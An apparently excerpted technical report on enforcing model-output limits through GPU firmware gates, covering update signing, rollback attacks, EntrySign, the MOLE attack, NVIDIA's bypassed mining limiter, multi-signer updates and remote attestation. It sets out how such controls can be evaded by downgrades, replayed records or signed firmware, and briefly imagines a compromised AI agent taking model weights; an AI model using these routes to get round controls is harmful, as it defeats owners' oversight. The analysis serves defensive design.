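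A firmware gate could do without lasting storage on the GPU by adapting the licences from Petrie's proposed off-switch, which are single-use and lapse when the chip loses power. The gate would send a random number to the model owner's server, which would deduct 10 releases from the partner's 100 and return a signed grant tied to that random number. The gate would count down from 10 in on-chip memory and then request another grant. The partner would lose at most 10 releases in a power cut, and the GPU would have no lasting storage to wear out.

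This moves the rollback problem to the model owner's server, which the cloud operator cannot access. The owner still occasionally has to restore systems from backup after a fault or a bad configuration. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* observes that systems that prevent all rollbacks also block this legitimate recovery, and it proposes allowing rollbacks that an explicit policy authorises. *SvTPM* keeps the number of failed login attempts in a hardware counter, so a user can restore an earlier state of the virtual TPM without resetting that number. A model owner could likewise keep its release counts in separate hardware or with several witnesses, and restore its policies and customer records freely.

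The gate would need to connect to the owner about once every 10 releases. If the connection failed, the partner would soon stop receiving log-probabilities but would still get ordinary answers. Before signing a grant, the owner would need proof that the random number came from a genuine GPU running the approved gate, because a program imitating the gate could obtain a grant of 10 releases and ignore the limit.

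## Updating the firmware without breaking the guarantee

A model owner that approves one version of the gate will later have to approve another. Most firmware has flaws, and a vendor that finds one in the gate must be able to replace the code on GPUs already in use. But the same update mechanism lets whoever holds the vendor's signing key replace a working gate with one that releases everything. The vendor could prevent this by making the code permanent, but then it couldn't fix any flaws.

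An update also puts the count at risk. Suppose the evaluation partner has received 99 of its 100 log-probability responses when the vendor issues a new version. If the new firmware starts from zero, the partner can obtain another 100. If the new firmware cannot read the old record, the partner loses its last response. If the cloud operator can reinstall the old version afterwards, both versions might release a 100th response.

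### How each step of an update can lose the gate

A secure update starts with a signature check. The device holds the vendor's public key, or a fingerprint of it, in memory that nobody can rewrite, and rejects any image not signed with the matching private key. An update can still remove the gate if the check accepts a forgery, someone steals the private key, or the vendor signs an image without it. The signature also has to cover the version number, or an attacker could relabel an old image as a new one.

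Next, the device compares the version number with a minimum stored in fuses. Without this check, old firmware with a known flaw would still load, because its signature is still valid. The check doesn't protect the gate if the vendor fixes a flaw but forgets to raise the minimum, or if a bad release has a higher version number than the good one before it. Because the number of fuses is limited, it makes sense for the vendor to keep a separate security version that increases only when a release fixes a flaw. Thirty-two fuses, for example, would allow 32 increases.

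The device then measures the image by hashing it and keeps the result for attestation. A device that hashes one copy and runs another would report a gate that isn't running. The same problem arises if the measurement covers the code but not the setting that turns the gate on.

New firmware usually takes effect only after a restart. Until then, the old gate keeps running, even if the operator's inventory already lists the new version as installed. A GPU also has several control processors, and a new gate on one and old firmware on another might treat different memory regions as protected. The gate should hold back protected releases until all the relevant processors run compatible versions.

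Most devices keep a recovery image in case an update fails. This copy is often old, and an attacker might force the device to use it by corrupting the main image or cutting the power during a write. The safest recovery image would only accept a new signed image, and would not load models, release protected data or write to the count. The recovery image also has to meet the minimum version, so the vendor must update it before raising the minimum. Otherwise, a failed update could leave the GPU unable to start.

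### EntrySign

Google researchers recently found that AMD's Zen processors accepted forged signatures on microcode, the updatable low-level code that carries out complex CPU instructions. The flaw, known as EntrySign, could let an attacker with administrator access to the host load malicious microcode, according to Google's advisory (Openwall, 2025). The researchers demonstrated this on Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors.

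A signature normally covers a short hash of an update instead of the whole update, so nobody should be able to find a second input with the same hash. AMD calculated this hash with CMAC, a function designed for parties who share a secret key. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that anyone with the key can follow the intermediate values and adjust an input until the result matches. Every Zen processor needs the same key to check the same update, so extracting it from one chip would expose all the others. The researchers found that AMD's key was a published example from a US standards document. AMD had used it from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4.

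With this key, the researchers could make new public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's. They could also make a microcode update that had the same signature as something AMD had signed. They didn't need AMD's private key, so protecting that key better would not have stopped them.

The flaw put confidential virtual machines at risk because their protection depends on the CPU. AMD acknowledged that an attack could cause a virtual machine to lose its SEV protection. Google added that an attacker could compromise dynamic root of trust measurement, which measures software afresh after a computer has started.

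AMD's repair replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. AMD cannot change the original check, which is in the processor's read-only memory, so the repair must be reapplied each time the machine starts. TechSpot notes that malicious microcode does not survive a power cycle either. The repair therefore needs to load first, so AMD updated its separate security processor to put the new check in place before the main cores can install any microcode.

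Some platforms also needed new SEV firmware before attestation could show that the repair was active. A virtual machine can now read whether the repair is active from its attestation report. The check matters because, before the disclosure, a member of the mailing list asked whether a downgrade could bypass the fix, and one of the Google researchers replied that he wasn't sure. An owner who requires the repaired version in the report can at least refuse a machine that has reverted to an older one.

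Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, 83 days later. Both companies planned to keep the flaw secret until 3 February 2025, but ASUS mentioned the fix on a motherboard support page in January. AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products on 7 April, with a fix for its Zen 5 server processors due that month.

The repair was still causing problems a year later. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix requires a new BIOS (the computer's startup firmware) from the machine's manufacturer, because an old BIOS cannot verify microcode in the new signature format. If an older Linux kernel tries to load such microcode, the processor may revert to the version in the old BIOS, which could be years out of date. Newer kernels avoid this by detecting an old BIOS and loading the last compatible microcode, from October 2025. As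 of April, Ubuntu had this working in its 26.04 release and was still preparing it for earlier ones.

A GPU vendor that changed how its firmware signatures work could face a similar transition. If an update fails, the gate should stay at its current version or shut off protected releases. It should never fall back to the old version's minimum.

### FAARM and firmware with no signature check

Some GPUs, including Arm's Mali GPUs, do not check their firmware's signature. Mali's driver loads firmware for an embedded control processor from an ordinary file. An attack called MOLE used this to install malicious firmware, which read protected GPU memory at more than 40 MB/s and could alter an AI model's results. The attacker needed control of the operating system's kernel but not physical access. The attack broke the assumption that the firmware inside the GPU's protected boundary is the vendor's.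 At 40 MB/s, an attacker could copy out the top-20 lists for all 100 of the partner's responses in about a tenth of a second, and the full logit vectors in a little over five minutes.

*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) proposes a defence that uses the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The monitor intercepts each firmware load, checks the vendor's signature and the version number, copies the image into protected memory, and locks that memory so that the driver cannot overwrite it. In tests with 50 attempts per case, FAARM rejected every altered image and every old version. The procedure took 1.56 ms on average, including 1.34 ms for the hash and signature. Hasan compares this with a typical GPU start-up time of more than 100 ms.

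Hasan ran these tests in Google Colab, an online service for running Python, rather than on a Mali GPU. The tests emulated the driver, the monitor and the memory lock, and kept the version counter in a JSON file. The results suggest that the logic of the checks works, but they are weak evidence about a real chip, where the main uncertainty is whether the hardware lock holds against a hostile driver.

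A test on hardware would probably also have exposed a mistake in the published procedure, which accepts an image only if its version is higher than the last one accepted. Mali firmware loads each time the GPU starts, so the second start would reject the version that the first had accepted. The device should accept any version at or above a minimum, and raise that minimum in a separate step.

### Carrying the count into the new version

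The gate encrypts its record of the count before saving it. Engineers call this sealing if the chip recreates the key only under set conditions, such as when specific firmware is running. Those conditions determine what happens to the partner's 99 after an update.

| The key depends on | When the new version starts | If someone reinstalls the old version |
|---|---|---|
| The exact firmware image | It cannot read the 99 | It reads its own old record |
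| The signer alone | It reads the 99 | It reads old and new records |
| The signer and a minimum version | It reads the 99 | It cannot read records the new version has saved |

Sealing the record to the exact firmware image is the strictest choice, but after every update the gate can't read its own record unless the old firmware re-encrypted it for the new version beforehand. This can work for a routine release, but it means trusting the old firmware to do the transfer when the vendor may have just found a flaw in it.

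If the key depends only on the signer, the new version can read the record without help, but so can anything else the vendor has signed for that chip, including the flawed version. An attacker who reinstalls that version could use the flaw to lower the count or copy the keys stored with it.

Adding a minimum version closes this gap. One way to do it is with a chain of hashes. Let *S* be a secret built into the chip, *H* a one-way hash function, and *N* the highest version the chip will ever support. The key for version *v* is

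K_v = H^(N−v)(S),

which means applying *H* to the secret *N* − *v* times. Version 6 can calculate version 5's key by hashing its own key once more, since K₅ = H(K₆). Version 5 cannot go the other way without reversing the hash. A small permanent program in the chip would have to read the image's signed version, pass on the right key and hide *S* until the next restart.

However, the chain does not destroy the old record. Suppose version 6 reads the count of 99, releases response 100 and saves the new count under its own key. The operator still has the copy that version 5 saved at 99, and could reinstall version 5 and supply that copy. Version 5 could then decrypt it and release another response, the partner's 101st in total. The protected fingerprint of the current record, which guards against ordinary rollback, should prevent this because it now matches only version 6's record. But if version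 5's flaw is in the fingerprint comparison, only the fuses can prevent the extra response, by stopping version 5 from starting.

The order of the migration therefore matters:

1. The old firmware stops protected releases and counts any unfinished reservation as spent. If response 100 was under way, the record becomes 100.
2. The device starts the new firmware but keeps protected releases off.
3. The new firmware checks the old record against the fingerprint, saves a copy under its own key and replaces the fingerprint in a single write.
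4. The device raises the minimum version in the fuses.
5. Protected releases resume.

If the power fails before the fingerprint changes, either version can continue from 99. If it fails between steps 3 and 4, the device might fall back to version 5, which cannot read the new record and should refuse protected releases. After step 4, only the new version can start.

The migration also has to carry over the rest of the extraction state, which Das says can include the security epoch and the authorities already used. If the list of used authorities is lost, someone could replay the authority for release 99 even though the count is correct.

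### When the new version is worse

Raising the fuses before the first protected release rules out a return to the old version before the new one has carried out a release. If version 6 then rejects valid requests, the operator cannot go back to version 5. The vendor has to issue a version 7, perhaps containing most of version 5's code, and the partner has to wait until then for its last response.

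A vendor can reduce this risk by first trying the update on a few GPUs with a small test allowance. If a release doesn't fix a flaw, the vendor can also leave the security version unchanged, so that the old and new firmware share a key and the operator can revert. After the operator reverts, the fingerprint must still match the latest record, and the old firmware must be able to read the new record's format.

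### Who may authorise a reset

A record may be unrecoverable if the storage fails or a faulty update saves the count in a form that no version can read. A gate that finds no valid record should treat the allowance as exhausted until someone authorises a new one.

The cloud operator is a poor choice to sign a replacement limit because it could damage records on purpose. The vendor does not know how many responses the partner is due, and a general reset command with the vendor's signature would work on every GPU that accepts it. The model owner set the original limit, so it should sign any replacement. The permission should name one GPU, one partner and one amount, and include a fresh random number from the GPU so that nobody can reuse the permission. It should grant additional releases instead of setting the count to zero. If the owner has logged 99 responses, the owner can grant one more.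 If the logs are incomplete, the owner has to decide how many extra responses it can tolerate.

Malicious firmware could ignore this rule unless fixed circuits also checked the owner's signature, as in the divided design described earlier.

If the owner's server keeps the count and sends the GPU small single-use grants, an update has almost nothing to migrate. The update restarts the GPU, the unused grant expires, and the new firmware requests another. This seems better than any of the sealing schemes for the evaluation partner, who needs only 100 responses.

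### NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA has already tried to enforce a usage policy on GPUs that customers owned. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that the company wanted to sell to gamers. NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the drivers for its new RTX 3060 would detect attributes of Ethereum mining and cut the mining rate by about half. The company also introduced a separate line of processors for miners.

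PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports NVIDIA's explanation that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. The driver applied the limit, and signature checks were supposed to stop anyone from substituting a driver without it.

NVIDIA itself released such a driver in March 2021. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that version 470.05 went to developers and to people testing early releases of Windows. Two German technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that it let the RTX 3060 mine at full speed. NVIDIA confirmed that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

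The withdrawal came too late because copies were already in circulation. The cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine, and it had no expiry date. Smith expected Windows miners to be able to use it indefinitely. The damage was limited because large mining operations mostly used Linux, for which there was no such driver, and because a check on the card's PCIe connection still kept the limiter active in some configurations.

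A minimum version would not have stopped this release, because 470.05 was newer than the drivers that enforced the limit. NVIDIA could have raised the minimum in a later release, but a miner earning about $5 a day from each card had no reason to install it. But if a vendor made the same mistake with a gate, a model owner could remove that version from its list of approved firmware and refuse to send weights or grants to any GPU running it.

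NVIDIA extended the limiter to more of its cards in May 2021, and mining software began to work around it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the mining program NBMiner first recovered 70% of the full rate. Miners could also use a card's whole capacity by mining two cryptocurrencies at once, possibly because the limiter detected one particular kind of work.

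In May 2022, NiceHash, a mining software company, announced that it had fully bypassed the limiter on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Tom's Hardware tested the bypass independently in *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. The speed of an RTX 3080 Ti rose from 77 million hashes per second to between 108 and 110 million, while a card with the third version of the limiter stayed at around 65 million. Less than two weeks later, on 19 May, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported NiceHash's claim of a 90% unlock for that version.

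A release gate in locked firmware that refuses everything except approved outputs should be harder to evade than the limiter, which ran largely in a driver on the customer's own computer and had to recognise mining from the way a program behaved. But the 470.05 release did not depend on either weakness. The vendor's own signed code removed the policy, and that could happen to a gate anywhere in the firmware.

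### The stolen certificates

While the limiter was in use, an intruder also stole employee credentials and proprietary information from NVIDIA. The company confirmed the theft, in an incident on 23 February 2022, to FOX Business (*Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*). Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* identifies the thieves as a group called Lapsus$, which threatened to publish the data unless NVIDIA removed the mining limits.

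The leaked files included two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign drivers and other programs. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* lists them as valid from 2011 to 2014 and from 2015 to 2018. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with expired certificates. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reports that within days, researchers found malware that carried NVIDIA's signature.

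The theft of driver certificates shows that a policy lock can make its maker a target, and that an expiry date is useless if the device ignores it. It is not evidence that the thieves also obtained keys for GPU firmware, because a vendor can store those separately. A GPU without a trustworthy clock cannot tell whether a certificate has expired. It could instead hold fingerprints of several vendor keys and a fuse to disable each one, letting the vendor permanently retire a stolen key.

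### Sharing control of updates

A vendor can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. Hasan assumes this arrangement for FAARM, with the module kept offline. The module makes the key hard to copy, but anyone who can get a firmware image into the signing queue can still get it signed, including an employee who submits the wrong image by mistake.

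FlexHEG, the proposal for adding auditable processors to AI accelerators, would take this power away from any single company. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device should accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. Their pseudocode hashes the firmware, ignores unknown and duplicate signers, and stops once it has *k* valid signatures. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while changing a setting within an agreed range might need fewer signatures. An update could also change the list of signers or the voting rule, so an attacker who won one vote could control all later ones. For a gate, such a change should therefore need the largest majority.

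Suppose there are five signers, each with a 1% chance of losing its key to an attacker and a 5% chance of being unavailable when a vote is needed. If these events are independent, the results are:

| Signatures required | Attacker holds enough keys | Too few signers available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | Under 0.0001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00000001% | 23% |

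Requiring three of five signatures looks like a good compromise, but it assumes too much independence among the signers. If every signer relies on the vendor's description of a closed image, all five might sign a faulty release like driver 470.05. The extra signatures guard against mistakes only if some signers can build the firmware from source or test whether the gate still works. The device also needs to enforce a minimum firmware version, because an old flawed release would still have three valid signatures.

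A public update log would also keep a vendor under pressure from secretly sending special firmware to one customer, because the device would refuse any image that came without proof of an entry in the log. Showing that no such firmware exists is hard without a log. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signer can easily prove that it signed an update, but proving that it did not would probably take hardware evidence from every device that holds its key. The log prevents nothing, though, unless someone examines its entries.

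Delaying activation gives people time to do that. If a new image cannot run until seven days after its entry appears, the model owner can test it, and the rightful holder of a stolen key may notice a release it never made. To enforce the delay, the device needs a reliable source of time or a signed statement from the log that seven days have passed. Someone must also be able to cancel the update during the delay.

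Customer consent best protects an individual owner. The GPU could install whatever the vendor signs but unlock an owner's keys and allowance only for images on a list that the owner has signed. A thief with the vendor's key could then install malicious firmware but could not access the partner's remaining response. On a shared GPU, an owner who rejected an update would lose only its own protected releases. The chip's permanent code has to enforce the list, because new firmware could otherwise approve itself. The owner must also withhold the model's weights until it approves the image, since hostile firmware that runs the model can read the logits directly. A small company may have little basis for judging closed firmware and would probably follow a larger company's judgement.

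### Making operators install an update

These controls make it harder to install bad firmware, but an operator may also refuse a good update. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough when a device only has to report which rules it follows, because the report will identify an old version. If everyone has to follow the new rules, they suggest renewable licences, like those in the off-switch proposals, that specify the lowest firmware version allowed. The operator could deliver the licence by any route, so the accelerator would not need an internet connection.

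An operator can avoid an update only until the current licence expires, so a three-month licence could allow up to three months on flawed firmware. Shorter licences reduce this period but create more work, and an accelerator stops if its licence is late. For isolated data centres, Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. They also warn that if a device measures its licence in processor cycles instead of real time, the operator could save up usage by leaving the device idle.

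Grants for a release gate can use the same rule with less disruption, because ordinary answers need no grant and continue as before. If the owner sends the GPU permission for ten releases at a time and each grant specifies a minimum firmware version, an operator who avoids an update can obtain at most ten more protected responses, provided the gate still counts correctly. Saving the grant for later does not increase that number.

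A buyer may want a promise that future updates will never make its hardware useless. Petrie and Aarne describe a minimal firmware version that nobody can revoke, which would run the accelerator at reduced performance. They acknowledge that nobody could repair a security flaw in that version without the user's cooperation, which is a major drawback. A release gate can offer a safer promise, because its permanent fallback could return ordinary answers indefinitely and never make protected releases. A flaw that exposed logits directly would still defeat this fallback.

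### The cost of waiting during an emergency

Delay does the most harm when attackers already know about a flaw. A seven-day delay would have added little to the 83 days AMD took to deliver its first EntrySign fix. But the days after a patch appears are more dangerous than the days before, because attackers can compare the old and new images to find what changed, and they can see from a public log when to look. The log could show only the image's hash at first and publish the image when it activates. That would hide the flaw for longer, but outsiders couldn't examine the image during the delay.

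The provider can often act without waiting for new code. If the flaw lets someone obtain extra release authorities, the model owner can advance the security epoch and stop issuing grants. The partner then has to wait for response 100. If the flaw lets the serving software bypass the gate, cancelling the authorities does not help, because the attacker does not use them. The only sure remedy is to take the model off the affected GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, leaving 1,000 GPUs idle for seven days would cost about $500,000, so a provider might be tempted to leave the model running.

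A separate process for adding restrictions would make this choice easier. The device could keep a signed list of blocked commands, blocked output types and maximum allowances, and accept a new list immediately if it only added blocks or lowered allowances. Firmware can check this by comparing the two lists. Two of the five signers might be enough to approve such a list, because at worst they could misuse the process to stop protected releases and some GPU functions. Removing a restriction would need the normal three signatures and the seven-day delay.

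Some flaws will still need new code immediately, and no device can verify that arbitrary new code only adds restrictions. In these cases, four of the five signers could waive the delay. Under the assumptions above, this waiver would be unavailable about 2.3% of the time. Each owner would still decide whether to unlock its own keys for the emergency version. An owner that wanted to examine the patch first could keep its model off those GPUs until it had done so, without delaying the other owners.

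## What remote attestation can tell a verifier

An owner that wants to examine an emergency patch before trusting it needs to know which GPUs are already running it, and remote attestation can show this fairly well. The owner also needs to know whether the gate is on, whether anyone can roll back its count, and whether log-probabilities can leave by another path. Attestation provides weaker evidence on these points because they depend on what the firmware does as well as which firmware the GPU loaded.

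### One GPU attestation, from challenge to verdict

NVIDIA's GPUs attest through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol that lets one component request another's certificates and signed measurements, and lets the two agree on encryption keys. On the H100, the driver in the confidential virtual machine starts the SPDM session, and the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU, responds. In the procedure that Gu and colleagues traced, the verifier runs in the same virtual machine, but a model owner could have the evidence sent to its own server.

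The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, to include in its request. The GPU must sign the nonce together with its measurements, so an operator cannot answer with a report saved before someone turned off the gate.

The GPU signs reports with an attestation key that is separate from the identity key fused into the chip. It derives the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of certain firmware, and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. If the measured firmware changes, the attestation key should change too.

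Before requesting the report, the verifier assembles a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its identity. The driver supplies those for the GPU's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate. It checks each signature up to the root and queries an online NVIDIA service to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate. That exchange should also include a nonce, or an attacker could replay a response from before a certificate was revoked.

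The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a setting. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware. The verifier uses these versions to download the matching reference values from NVIDIA, checks their signatures, and compares them with the records. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its READY state, in which it accepts work.

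A gate built into the GSP's firmware would change that firmware's hash, so this procedure should distinguish a GPU with the gate from one without it. But NVIDIA makes the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service, so an owner that runs its own verifier still relies mostly on NVIDIA for both the evidence and the values it is checked against.

### Reading past the overall verdict

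A verifier cannot rely on a good GPU result alone, because the TEE.fail attack paired a genuine GPU report with a forged CPU report. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a combined result for Intel confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It contains separate judgements on the CPU's protected environment, the guest operating system and each GPU. An optional field states whether the verifier could prove that these parts belong together. An owner should require this field, although someone with a stolen CPU attestation key might be able to forge the link too.

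The draft's sample result is "affirming" for the whole machine and each of its parts. But the CPU section lists the platform's status as "OutOfDate", along with two Intel security advisories, and the GPU section shows that the verifier found no reference values for the fuses or for some of the firmware microcode.

The sample is only an illustration and seems to mix two machines. Its model field decodes to GH100, the chip in the H100, while its measurements are for GB100, a Blackwell chip. Even so, a real verifier could follow an equally lenient policy. A release gate depends on fuses to keep the debug ports locked and on firmware for almost everything else, so an owner should reject a result that lacks a reference value for either.

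### Fourteen claims about the gate

Neither NVIDIA's procedure nor the combined format has a field for release control. Das sketches the missing fields as claims in an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a signed format for attested statements that the IETF published as RFC 9711 in April 2025. He describes the claim names as illustrative and does not ask to register them.

The table rates each claim in his example by how a verifier could know it is true. "Measured" means the device hashes or reads the item itself and includes the result in its signed report. "Derivable" means a verifier that knows how the measured components behave can work out the value. "Asserted" means the running firmware reports the value and nothing else confirms it. The ratings assume a well-designed gate in GPU firmware.

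| Claim | Example value | Basis | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `release_control_profile` | model-state-finality-v1 | Derivable | A list of what each firmware version implements |
| `release_control_enabled` | true | Measured | The report covers this setting, and the device locks it until reset |
| `model_identity` | A hash of the model | Measured | The gate hashes the weights as they load |
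| `release_policy_id` | policy-frontier-model-17 | Asserted | A name only, so a hash of the policy would be better |
| `security_epoch` | 42 | Asserted | The gate reads the current value correctly |
| `extraction_state_id` | extract-state-model-17 | Asserted | The gate names the right record |
| `extraction_state_commitment` | A hash of the state | Asserted | The gate has counted correctly |
| `rollback_protection` | true | Derivable | Evidence about the storage as well as the firmware |
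| `finality_sink_id` | gpu-egress-sink-04 | Asserted | A name only, so the device certificate is a better identifier |
| `finality_sink_class` | ACCELERATOR_EGRESS | Derivable | Knowledge of the firmware's design |
| `destination_binding_supported` | true | Derivable | Knowledge of the firmware's design |
| `authority_consumption_mode` | ATOMIC_STATE_CONSUMPTION | Derivable | Knowledge of the firmware's design |
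| `alternate_egress_control` | true | Derivable | Evidence about every path out of the GPU |
| `release_control_assurance` | HARDWARE_PROTECTED | Derivable | The verifier's own judgement of the design |

All seven derivable values depend on a measurement of the gate. Das lists a fifteenth claim for this purpose, `release_control_measurement`, but his example omits it. The ordinary firmware records could supply the measurement instead, but without one or the other, the verifier would have to trust the device's own claims about itself. Anyone could edit Das's Python program, for example, to report `rollback_protection` and `alternate_egress_control` as true.

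The format from Kostal and colleagues offers a possible remedy, because it keeps values copied from the device separate from those the verifier works out. Claims that the verifier can derive should go in the verifier's part, so that a device could not declare itself HARDWARE_PROTECTED.

### Evidence that other paths are closed

Das accepts that a bare "true" for `alternate_egress_control` is not sufficient. The verifier needs evidence about every component that enforces the claim. For the design with a single H100, that evidence would include:

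- hashes of the firmware on every processor that can move data
- the copy engines' permissions, showing that they can read only the approved buffers
- settings that show NVLink and detailed profiling are off
- fuse readings that show the debug ports are locked
- a reviewer's signed statement, tied to those hashes and settings, that this combination closes the listed paths

The reviewer's statement matters most, because a verifier can't learn anything about data paths from a firmware hash until someone has studied that firmware. The driver sets up copies while the GPU is running, so a startup reading of the copy engines' permissions is of little use unless the hardware locks them until the next reset.

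Even with all this evidence, the accurate value for the H100 design would be "false", because seven of its 14 paths were still open. A list would be more useful than one true-or-false value. It could mark each path as gated, disabled or open, and estimate the leak rate of each open path. An owner could then accept a slow leak through timing but reject a GPU with a working debug port. If several GPUs share the model, the owner would need a list for each one.

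### Evidence that nobody can wind back the count

The firmware's hash alone cannot support `rollback_protection`, because the count will probably sit in a separate chip. Two GPUs could run identical firmware even if only one board has replay-protected flash. The verifier would also need a certificate from the storage chip and proof that the chip is paired with this GPU. The measured gate would have to refuse protected releases whenever its record did not match the protected fingerprint.

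The owner can partly test the claim by remembering the highest count it has seen and rejecting any report with a lower one. This test doesn't detect the erasure of releases made since the last check. If the owner last saw a count of 60 and the gate has since reached 100, an operator who restores the record saved at 60 can obtain 40 more responses without the owner seeing the count drop.

If the owner's server keeps the count and issues small single-use grants, the verifier only has to establish that a restart destroys any unused grant. This follows from the firmware's design if the grant exists only in on-chip memory.

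### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the GPU loaded an approved image, but that image may still fail to enforce the rule. If an approved version sometimes counts two simultaneous releases as one, every GPU running it will pass attestation, both before and after someone finds the flaw. Das writes that attestation cannot prove a security property that the measured code "does not actually enforce". NVIDIA's driver 470.05 lacked the mining limiter but had a genuine signature, and a verifier would have accepted it if NVIDIA had published reference values for it. Only reviewing the source code and testing the device can reduce the risk that an approved image fails to enforce the rule.

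The firmware may also change after the device measures it. A compromised driver might exploit a flaw in one of the GSP's command handlers and overwrite the part of the gate that checks the count. The recorded hash would still match, because the device calculated it when the image loaded. A fresh nonce would not expose the change either, because it only shows that the signature is new, and the measurement may still be old. If the attacker could also use the attestation key, the GPU could keep producing valid reports indefinitely.

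Measuring the firmware again while it runs could detect altered code if the attacker cannot reach the measuring code. But changing only data, such as the count, would leave the code's hash unchanged. Restarting the GPU and attesting it again is more reliable because the restart loads a clean copy of the firmware, although the attacker could then exploit the same flaw again.

### Proving a count without revealing customer activity

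If every report included the exact count, the cloud operator or an outside verifier could see how heavily the partner was using the model. Das warns that a count could also expose the provider's internal limits. He suggests reporting a commitment, a range or a statement that the state is acceptable instead.

A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. The gate can calculate

*C* = *H*(*n* ‖ *r*),

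where *n* is the count, *r* is a long random number, ‖ joins the two, and *H* is a hash function. In a dispute, the gate reveals *n* and *r*, and anyone can check that they produce *C*. Without *r*, the commitment would hide nothing, because an operator could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The gate should also choose a new *r* for each report. If it reused the same one, *C* would change only after a release, and anyone who collected enough reports could count the changes.

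The commitment does not show that *n* is within the limit, but a zero-knowledge range proof can show that the hidden number lies between 0 and 100. This usually needs a more algebraic kind of commitment, and it does not prove that the hidden number matches how many responses have left the GPU. A verifier already has to trust the gate to count correctly, so the gate's signed statement that the count is within the limit is just as convincing and much simpler. Range proofs seem more useful for a model owner that wants to satisfy an auditor later, because the auditor may trust the gate's signed commitment but not the owner.

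A range such as "76 to 100" still shows roughly how much of the allowance the partner has used, while a pass or fail shows only whether the allowance has run out. It is probably best to give outsiders the pass or fail and send the exact number, encrypted, to the owner, who needs it to check its own records.

The device certificate can also expose activity, because anyone who sees two reports can tell whether they came from the same GPU. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, an April 2026 list of the remote attestation group's documents, includes a draft on Direct Anonymous Attestation, in which a device proves that it belongs to a group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. This could suit outside auditors, but the owner would still need to know which GPU holds each grant.

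### Freshness after an epoch change or a restart

A nonce proves that the GPU signed its report after the verifier's request, but the resulting verdict can stay in use long after that. The sample verdict from Kostal and colleagues is valid for eight hours. If the owner advanced the security epoch just after the verifier issued that verdict, a relying party that checked only the expiry time could keep accepting it for almost eight hours.

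After an epoch change, the owner should discard every verdict from the earlier epoch, send a new nonce and require the new epoch number in the signed report. Das suggests advancing the epoch after a change of policy, model or firmware, after a revocation or an authorised reset of the count, and when recovering from a compromise.

The IETF group's draft on Epoch Markers could help a verifier check large numbers of GPUs. A central service called the Epoch Bell sends out markers, and each device includes the latest one in its evidence. The verifier would not need to send a separate nonce to every GPU, and the GPUs would not need trustworthy clocks. A marker shows roughly when a device produced its evidence. It is different from the security epoch, which determines which release authorities are valid. Das leaves the link between the two to later work.

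A restart also invalidates the old verdict, because the GPU may come back with different firmware, with the gate switched off or with an old count. The owner might not notice a brief restart, so the owner's trust should depend on something a restart destroys, such as a key pair that the GPU creates in on-chip memory each time it starts. After a restart, the GPU would need a new SPDM session, a new nonce and a full set of checks before making another protected release.

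### Releasing the model's key only when the gate is on

An operator can ignore a failed attestation unless failure has a consequence, such as the owner withholding the key to encrypted weights. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* directs builders of confidential AI services to release the model key only when the evidence matches the policy and includes a fresh nonce from the verifier. The key must stay out of storage visible to the host, and the system must fail closed if the evidence, reference values or policy do not match. The service should also log each attestation and key release without recording prompts, responses, weights, keys or customer data.

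With a firmware gate, the process could work as follows:

1. The GPU starts with the gate on and creates a new key pair in on-chip memory.
2. The owner's verifier sends a nonce. The GPU signs the nonce, its measurements and its new public key together.
3. The verifier checks the certificates, the measurements, the gate's setting and the security epoch.
4. The owner's key service encrypts the model key to the GPU's public key.
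5. The GPU recovers the model key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

The GPU has to include its public key in the signed report. Otherwise, an operator could attach its own public key to a genuine report and receive the model key.

An operator who turned off the gate would then have only an encrypted file. Current practice is weaker for this purpose because the key goes to the virtual machine. In the sample from Kostal and colleagues, the public key for receiving secrets belongs to the guest's virtual TPM. That is reasonable if the owner trusts everything in the virtual machine, but it would give a compromised AI agent in the serving software a chance to take the weights.

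### After the key has been delivered

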